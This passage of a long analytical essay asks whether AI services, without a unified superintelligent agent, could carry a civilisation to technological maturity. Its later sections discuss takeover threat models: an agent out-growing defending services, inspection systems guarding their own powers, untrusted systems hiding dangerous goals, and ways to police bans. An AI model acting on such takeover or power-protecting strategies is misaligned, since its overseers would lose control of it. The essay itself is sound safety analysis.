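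Aghion and colleagues warn that having an enormous amount of one input doesn't help much if another is scarce. They cite the history of computing, in which machines had become about 100 billion times faster at arithmetic since the Second World War, yet economic growth hadn't accelerated.

### The slowest part of the work

Suppose that people must still do 1% of the work of research at human speed. By Amdahl's law, research can then go at most 100 times as fast. At that speed, with a β of 3 and a constant number of people, a tenfold rise in technology would take about 333 years instead of 33,300, and a hundredfold rise about 333,000 years instead of 33 million. Faster or more numerous machines wouldn't shorten these times, because the human 1% sets the limit.

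The limit of 100 assumes that nothing can replace the slow work. Clancy imagines robots that can analyse data but can't run experiments. If extra analysis lets researchers make the same discovery with fewer experiments, the robots speed up research by more than the limit.

The human share may also keep shrinking. In another of Clancy's examples, people hand over 2.3% of their remaining research tasks to machines every year, which leaves them with 10% after a century and never quite zero. Progress then continues at a steady rate. It can't accelerate, because the human tasks still limit it, but the same people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as adding 2.3% more researchers every year. With a β of 3, a tenfold rise would take about 290 years and a hundredfold rise about 590, by which time people would be doing roughly a millionth of the tasks. The hundredfold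 rise would take over 300,000 years longer if the human share stayed at 1%. Automation at this rate would also let a civilisation escape Jones's shrinking-population trap, as long as it outpaced the fall in the number of researchers.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate how much weak links matter for the whole economy. They use a number σ for how easily one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, output rises by a factor of

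$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and by less at the preferred value of 0.3. Infinite productivity at half the work people now do, which is about a third of the economy, would raise output by 18% at 0.3. These results depend heavily on σ. At 0.75, the same change would more than triple output.

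The formula assumes that people keep their old tasks, but they could move to the ones that machines can't do. If only 1% of equally important research tasks still need people and everyone moves to those, a model of this kind with a σ of 0.3 allows a speed-up of about 720 times. This is about seven times the simple limit of 100, because the model lets fast work replace slow work to a modest extent.

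Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. They set β at 3 and in effect test for explosive growth by dividing θ by β. The ratio is 0.95 if machines keep improving as they have across private business, and 2.06 if all machines start improving as fast as computers. In the first case, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, it approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to a low rate that depends on how quickly people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. This low rate also assumes that the population grows by 1% a year.

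The ratio of 0.95 is so close to 1 that its accuracy matters, and it isn't very accurate. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT when industries had automated each task on a long list, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the ratio would be about 0.6 by their own rule of thumb.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's thinking sensible but considers it too pessimistic about the future. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in a later version of Jones's work. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and people in AI to weak links.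 For technological maturity, growth in 2040 matters much less than whether the last human tasks ever go away.

### Experiments, chips and buildings

Research would still have weak links even if machines replaced people completely. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of curing cancer. He says the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and an AI company can't avoid them by using more computing power.

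Suppose finding a drug takes five years and testing it takes ten. If services could find it instantly, the total would fall from 15 years to ten, making the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. But hospitals can test many drugs at once. If services found a thousand times as many good drugs and the civilisation could afford all the trials, a thousand times as many would reach patients each year, though each would still arrive ten years after its discovery.

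Slow experiments delay research more when each one depends on the result of the last. A chain of 100 ten-year experiments takes 1,000 years no matter how fast the thinking is, and a chain of 10,000 takes 100,000 years. More laboratories wouldn't help, although a good theory or simulation might let researchers skip some of the experiments. Even the longer chain eventually ends, so it delays progress but doesn't cause a plateau.

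Good estimates of how much of research consists of such steps are hard to find, but a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, implies one. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes him as predicting that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If a tenth of the work stayed at its present speed, research could speed up at most tenfold, which is the speed-up he predicts. So even a very optimistic forecast is compatible with AI failing to speed up a fairly large share of research. Blekhman thinks the forecast is too optimistic, because champions of earlier technologies made similar predictions that didn't come true.

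AI research has slow experiments too, since training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so adding more of them leaves fewer chips for experiments unless the total grows. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists computing power and data from real-world experiments among the possible bottlenecks, but gives no figures. It adds that people may not notice a bottleneck until they have removed the ones before it. For example, hardly anyone saw how important the electricity supply would be until companies started spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

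Construction can take even longer. Narayanan says factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to rearrange the buildings and retrain the workers. In Freitas's design for a self-replicating probe, the factory alone takes 500 years to grow. Better machines could shorten these times, but some processes face physical limits. Aghion and colleagues mention power stations, which can't turn heat into work more efficiently than thermodynamics allows. Such a limit slows economic growth but doesn't prevent technological maturity, because a civilisation whose power stations are close to the limit is already mature in that respect.

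### Does human oversight slow research down?

Drexler argues that people can keep control of AI research without slowing it down. People who take part in the research itself may delay it, because the next step has to wait for them. But they can instead guide research by setting its objectives and judging its results, or monitor it for signs of danger and intervene when they find one. Drexler says guidance and monitoring can both happen outside the inner loop in which AI technology improves AI technology, so the loop doesn't have to wait for people.

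Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck. He divides a software project into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody can take responsibility for. AI has sped up the coding, but he says that was only about a third of the work. If the other two-thirds take as long as before, the whole project can go at most 1.5 times as fast, and he thinks those parts are growing. He compares the worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the heavy lifting. The programmer Willison (2026) partly disagrees. He finds that AI helps him with deciding and verifying too, though he says his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problem.

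*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes a point much like Narayanan's, that computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Drexler would call these decisions guidance, and he is right that research can continue while people make them. But guiding research without pausing it gets harder as the research gets faster. If services work 100 times as fast as human researchers did, they do what used to be eight years of work during a month-long review. People must either make the services wait or always check old results. Anthropic has run into a mild version of this problem, because human code review became a bottleneck once AI was writing more of the code.

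Drexler also limits his claim to basic AI technology, such as algorithms and training methods. He expects many practical applications to need repeated rounds of development with extensive human involvement, and leaves them out of the argument. Yet most of what technological maturity requires, from medicines to starships, is a practical application. He says elsewhere that oversight adds value to engineering design, because finding out what people want is part of the job. That seems right, but such oversight can still take time.

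Narayanan's case has weakened since his July talk, when he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of human science. AI has since supplied the main ideas for several famous proofs, although people chose the problems.

He also argues that people *should* set clear boundaries on the work they hand over. If a civilisation requires people to approve every important step, it chooses to make human approval the weak link. Drexler's arrangement for strategic decisions, in which services only suggest options, would keep the delay small.

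### More papers, but how much more science?

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

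The effect on science as a whole was less encouraging. Papers that used AI covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than other papers, measured by their spread in an embedding of scientific texts. Scientists' engagement with one another's work was also 22% lower. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards subjects that already have plenty of data, and so automates established fields more than it opens new ones.

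Three times as many papers covering 5% less ground could still be a large gain if the extra papers contain discoveries. Part of the difference in output may exist because different kinds of scientists adopt AI, although the difference persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. Most of their data cover research that used older kinds of machine learning, so the study is better evidence about scientists using tools than about services that do the research themselves.

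In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more papers mean more progress. The number of papers rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam. Scientists can read only a limited number of papers, so a flood of new ones makes it harder for an original idea to get noticed.

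They also worry about mistakes. Even before generative AI, machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields, and people waste time when they build on flawed results. AI could also keep a wrong theory alive by making its predictions more accurate. Ancient astronomers wrongly put the Earth at the centre of the planets' paths, but they still got good predictions by adding more and more small circles to those paths.

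A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum post about the essay, called the essay's framing misleading. The essay does begin with AI leaders' predictions about curing cancer and colonising space, but then mostly discusses how today's scientists use software. If human attention is what limits progress, services that can read every paper in a field would ease that limit, whereas scientists who only use AI to write more papers would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that science has slowed because the easy discoveries are gone, since new fields keep bringing more easy discoveries. If they are right, much of the fall in research productivity comes from how people organise science, and services could avoid some of it.

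AI doesn't always narrow research either. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the effects of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures that could take years to measure. After its predictions became available, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on other proteins. But laboratories kept measuring structures at almost the same rate as before, and Hill and Stein found no sign yet of more early drug development aimed at the newly predicted proteins.

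### How strong is the feedback?

The acceleration condition also applies to AI research, where each generation of models can help build the next. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone produce runaway growth. This would put the ratio of θ to β in AI research at about 0.1 to 0.2. Naam argues that AI developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace. He still expects AI to improve much faster than nearly any other technology, and he admits he may be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

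Noah Smith, who published the essay in September, says in his introduction that he is agnostic about whether there will be an explosion. He thinks it may not matter much in practice, because the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" either way. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues, much as Naam does, that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* takes seriously the possibility of systems that could fully build their own successors, and warns that people would be more likely to lose control of them.

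The mathematical results of October and November came after Naam's essay. They show that the models have become much better at research, but not whether each improvement now takes less effort than the one before, which is what his estimate is about. Even if he is right, reaching technological maturity doesn't require self-sustaining feedback. With a θ of 1 and a β of 3, the ratio is a third and growth keeps slowing, yet technology still rises tenfold in about 5,000 years.

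### A unified agent faces the same difficulty

Harder ideas and slow experiments would hold back a unified agent as well as services. The easy discoveries are gone for both, and an agent would have to wait ten years to learn whether a drug is safe after ten years. Naam's estimate, if it is correct, also makes it less likely that an agent could improve itself into superintelligence. So falling research productivity is a reason to prefer a unified agent only if services supply less research input than the agent would, or use it less well.

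If services are merely less efficient, progress is delayed. Suppose they waste half their work on handovers and duplicated effort. With constant research input, everything takes twice as long, so 333 years become 667. If research input grows by 1% a year, the services end up only about 70 years behind, and even wasting nine-tenths of their work would put them only about 230 years behind.

The gap between services and an agent is much larger if people must do a fixed share of the services' research while the agent does all of its own. If people do 1% of the work, the services can never work more than 100 times as fast as people, whereas the agent can keep getting faster by adding chips. This is a serious problem for Aguirre's tools, but less of one for Drexler's model, which lets services do nearly all the work. The agent's extra speed comes from removing people, which a civilisation could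 also do with services, and an agent would be slow too if its owners checked every result before it continued.

Markets could also fail to reward research that services depend on. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second. If machines become so fast that each product replaces the last almost immediately, nobody can profit from the human step, and innovation tapers off. An agent pursuing its own goals wouldn't need to profit from each discovery. But a civilisation can pay for research that markets neglect, as governments already do for much basic science.

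There is some evidence about how well services use what they have. OpenAI's October results suggest that a good deal of difficult research doesn't need a system with a lasting goal. Ord's estimate for swarms implies that dividing work makes it less efficient, though a unified agent that ran many copies of itself would presumably lose efficiency too. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, leaving one system in charge of a project for days did not give it good judgement.

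None of this compares services directly with a unified agent. A fair test would give the same model the same research problem and the same amount of computation under two arrangements. In one, a single system would work for months and keep all its memories. In the other, a series of services would each do a bounded part and pass on written results. If the single system did twice as well regardless of the project's length, the main drawback of using services would be slower progress. If its advantage kept growing with the length of the project, the hardest research might take services longer than any civilisation could last, which would be a strong argument for building the agent.

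## Could a civilisation relying on AI services last long enough to get there?

A civilisation can take its time over research only if it survives in the meantime and still has something to gain at the end. The potential gain is already shrinking, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach.

### The cost of waiting

Gravity holds the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group together, but the space between this group and the rest of the universe is expanding. Under the standard model of cosmology, the expansion will speed up until distances double every 12 billion years. Anything travelling to another group of galaxies has to cover the distance faster than it grows. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that even a signal sent today at light speed can never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies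 are closer than that.

Each year of delay takes about one light year off that radius. In percentage terms, the volume of a sphere shrinks three times as fast as its radius, so the share lost each year is

$$\frac{3}{16.5\times 10^{9}} \approx \frac{1}{5.5\times 10^{9}},$$

or about one part in 5 billion. That is roughly three galaxies a year. A delay of a million years costs about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years costs 2%, and a billion years costs 20%.

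With constant research input, a tenfold rise in technology might take 33,300 years. That delay would put about 100,000 galaxies out of reach, which is less than a thousandth of one per cent of those reachable now. Even the 33 million years for a hundredfold rise would lose less than 1%. Of the times worked out earlier, only the 22 billion years based on corn yields would put most of these galaxies out of reach.

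These percentages are about the same for ships travelling at 2% to 100% of light speed. Speed matters much more than delay, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed. If a civilisation spends an extra 10,000 years making its ships 1% faster, it loses 0.0002% of the galaxies by waiting but gains 3% by travelling faster. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore rejects "a grand strategy of haste".

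All this assumes that dark energy, which makes the expansion speed up, has the same density everywhere and at all times. Cosmologists have more reason to doubt this than when Ord wrote. According to *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), a review of evidence from a large galaxy-mapping project, the evidence that dark energy is changing reaches 4.2 standard deviations, but depends a lot on which supernova measurements are included. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard theory either. Ord thinks a modest departure from the theory would change little. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach. But some forms of dark energy would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, so a civilisation that waited might run out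 of time.

Delay also wastes the energy of stars that nobody is using. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, imagines ten billion people living around each of the ten trillion stars in our supercluster, and estimates that every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concludes that reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential, matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of their resources, whereas a civilisation that dies out loses everything. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

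This conclusion depends on caring about people who don't exist yet. Bostrom also considers a "person-affecting" view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Someone who holds this view must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the near certainty that people alive today will die of old age if medicine advances slowly. On this view, a 33,300-year path offers very little unless the cure for ageing comes near the beginning.

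### Surviving a long path

Bostrom's argument favours the slow path only if it really does improve the chance of arriving. If a civilisation has a probability *p* of dying out in each century, the chance that it fails to last *n* centuries is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The table applies this to four of the times worked out earlier with a β of 3.

| Length of path | Assumptions | Risk 1 in 10,000 per century | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
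|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 years | Tenfold rise, people do 1% of the work | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 5,000 years | Tenfold rise, research input grows in step with technology | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 33,300 years | Tenfold rise, constant research input | 3% | 28% | 96% |
| 333,000 years | Hundredfold rise, people do 1% of the work | 28% | 96% | almost 100% |

The first column is roughly the risk from nature. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and all other natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. The history of life gives a similar figure, since a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, or 10,000 centuries. Our own species has lasted at least 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk were 1 in 100 per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 500 million. Our own record is weaker evidence than it looks, because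 survivors will always find that their ancestors survived, but the record of other species doesn't have that problem.

Human-made risk is much higher. Ord estimates the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, nearly all of it from dangers such as engineered pandemics and AI. At that rate, a civilisation would have almost no chance of lasting 333 centuries.

But there is no reason for the rate to stay the same. If the risk started at 1 in 6 and halved every century, the total chance of failure, excluding natural risk, would be only about 30%, however long the path was. Most of that risk would come in the first three centuries. A civilisation on a slow path therefore needs to reduce its yearly risk early, for example by getting rid of large nuclear arsenals and learning to stop pandemics.

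Some human-made risk also comes from inventing things rather than from the passage of time. If each powerful new technology carries a 1% chance of disaster when people first use it, spreading the same inventions over a hundred times as many years doesn't increase this risk and leaves more time to prepare for each one. The slow path is more dangerous only when a threat persists, as with weapons kept ready to launch.

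Whether relying on AI services is safer than building a unified agent depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose an agent could do the same research within a few years, but building it carried a 10% chance of extinction. If we ignore later dangers on both paths, taking 33,300 years with AI services would be safer only if the average extinction risk along the way was below about 1 in 3,200 per century. Taking 333 years would be safer even if the risk was 3 in 100 per century.

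Ord notes that a civilisation can become more robust by spreading to independent settlements, much as a species outlasts its members. Suppose two independent settlements each have a 1 in 100 chance of dying out in any century, and the survivors always resettle an empty one by the end of the century. The chance of both dying out in the same century is 1 in 10,000, so the chance of failure over 33,300 years falls from 96% to about 3%. Each settlement would need to make all its own machines, or the loss of one could kill the other. Settling another star system needs much less than technological maturity, so a civilisation might get this protection fairly early.

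Distance protects less against war or a hostile AI, which could spread from one settlement to the next. Even if a civilisation survives, Ord warns that its values might drift so far that we could say something else had replaced it.

### Can people keep refusing to build an agent?

None of these calculations includes the chance that somebody builds a unified agent despite a ban. If the ban has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in any century, it has about a 97% chance of lasting 333 years but only a 4% chance of lasting 33,300. Faster research therefore helps much more by shortening the time the ban must last than by saving galaxies. But Drexler concedes that the services that speed up research also make agents easier to build.

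In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo doubts that a ban on building such agents would hold for long, because global coordination is hard and humans are generally bad at it. The agent might also arrive without anyone deciding to build it. Ngo imagines a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy one AI suggests or on how another carries it out. The company has no reason to keep the executive, so it joins the services into one system and tells it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. A ban would have to prevent thousands of ordinary business decisions like this one, as well as stop any laboratory that set out to build an agent.

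Drexler proposes using superintelligent-level services to prepare defences before a superintelligent agent exists, so that the world could withstand one. Some services would design attacks and others would design defences, competing in simulations biased in the attackers' favour. The civilisation would then deploy defences with a wide margin of safety. It would also monitor physical activity closely enough to work out the most that any untrusted group or machine could do, and intervene if that came too close to a real threat. Defenders would need to know what an agent had the means to do, but they wouldn't need to know its goals.

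Bostrom's superintelligent agent can take over because nobody else has comparable abilities. In Drexler's prepared world, a new agent would face services that are about as capable as it is and have far more computers, factories and sensors, so the first breach of a ban need not be a disaster.

Ngo expects unified agents to overtake services eventually, because their internal structure would be more efficient and they would work harder at improving themselves. Even a large head start wouldn't last if an agent could keep growing faster. If the services began with a million times the agent's resources and grew by 5% a year while the agent grew by 10%, the agent would catch up in about 300 years. The defenders therefore have to limit the agent's growth as well as start out stronger. Drexler's surveillance is meant to do this, but it would have to keep working for as long as the agent existed.

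His plan has other gaps, and he says it raises more questions than he can explore. It assumes that people prepare without serious opposition, and that defensive services arrive before dangerous ones. It also assumes that enough resources can defeat any attack, which may not be true of biological weapons, because an attacker needs only one virus that works while the defenders have to protect everyone.

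Enforcing the ban on unified agents might itself require something very like one. Human inspectors could read only a tiny sample of billions of service requests, so AI would have to do most of the monitoring, and it might have to act before a person could respond. The job also has no end date. If people gave a single system with general abilities the power to stop anyone and an open-ended order to prevent unified agents, that system would itself be a unified agent.

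A civilisation could avoid this by dividing the work. A city can police its streets for centuries even though every officer works shifts and eventually retires. Inspection services could likewise cover separate areas for fixed terms. Rival services would check their reports, and people would decide whether to renew their powers. This fits Drexler's view that security doesn't require one agent optimising the world. But for as long as the ban lasted, people would have to keep the inspection services from protecting their own powers.

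Aguirre's proposal would be simpler to police. Inspectors could enforce his cap on computation by counting chips and measuring electricity use, without having to decide whether a program has open-ended goals. Under Drexler's approach, the same foundation model could serve in a pool of services or at the centre of an agent, so inspectors would have to examine how people had connected and instructed it, which is much more intrusive.

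The cap limits research input, which lengthens the path to technological maturity, so the restraint has to last longer. Better algorithms would also keep reducing the computation needed to build an agent. If the requirement halved every ten years, it would fall about a thousandfold in a century. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and at some point it might rule out useful tools as well.

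Settling other stars would help protect a civilisation from extinction, but the distance would also make any ban on building agents harder to enforce. If a settlement ten light years away built an agent, people on Earth would learn of it ten years later, and ships travelling at a tenth of light speed would need another century to get there. A civilisation worried about this could send only probes with fixed instructions, or strengthen its defences at home before letting settlers leave.

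### Services as preparation for a later agent

Restraint could be temporary, even under Aguirre's proposal. Drexler thinks superintelligent-level services could greatly help people understand and solve the problem of controlling an agent. The services could study how goals form during training, attack proposed safeguards in simulation, and advise the people deciding whether an agent was ready to use.

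Drexler describes one way that even untrustworthy AI could help. Suppose developers have an opaque system that is very good at building AI but may have picked up dangerous goals. They can produce a range of such systems by returning to saved copies of its harmless predecessors and repeating the development with variations. These systems then compete to write the smallest program that can *learn* many kinds of task, such as translation, spacecraft design and theorem proving. Knowledge of geography, history or human affairs would make the program longer without improving its ability to learn, so the competition should remove that knowledge, along with the basis for any plan that depends on it. Developers can then train the small program on whatever each task requires.

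This could remove a hidden plan inherited from the original system. The final system may still be unsafe, because a clean learning program can acquire bad goals when developers train it on information about the world. If they wanted a unified agent, they would have to give it open-ended goals at that stage, and the hard part of the control problem would remain. Drexler offers the method as an example rather than a complete solution, and it applies to general learning ability in either model.

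Another reason he gives for waiting is that some agents might be persons in the moral sense, and people who built them carelessly could seriously harm them without realising it. Services might help people find out which systems can be harmed, and how, before creating any.

By Bostrom's way of counting, a fairly long wait could be worthwhile. A thousand years of preparation would mean losing about 0.00002% of the reachable galaxies. If the risk of extinction was 1 in 1,000 per century, there would also be about a 1% chance of dying out during the wait. The wait would therefore be worthwhile if it made the eventual agent a little more than one percentage point safer. At a risk of 1 in 100 per century, the agent would have to become about ten percentage points safer.

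If people accept a later agent, services only have to keep the civilisation alive and discover how to build an agent that people can safely use, rather than reach technological maturity by themselves. If their own research then stalls, people could turn to the agent to end the plateau. But that civilisation would be reaching maturity with a unified agent, so its success wouldn't vindicate the stronger claim that services can get there without one. The fallback also depends on services solving the control problem. If they can't, a civilisation whose research has stalled must choose between staying where it is and building an agent it doesn't know how to control.
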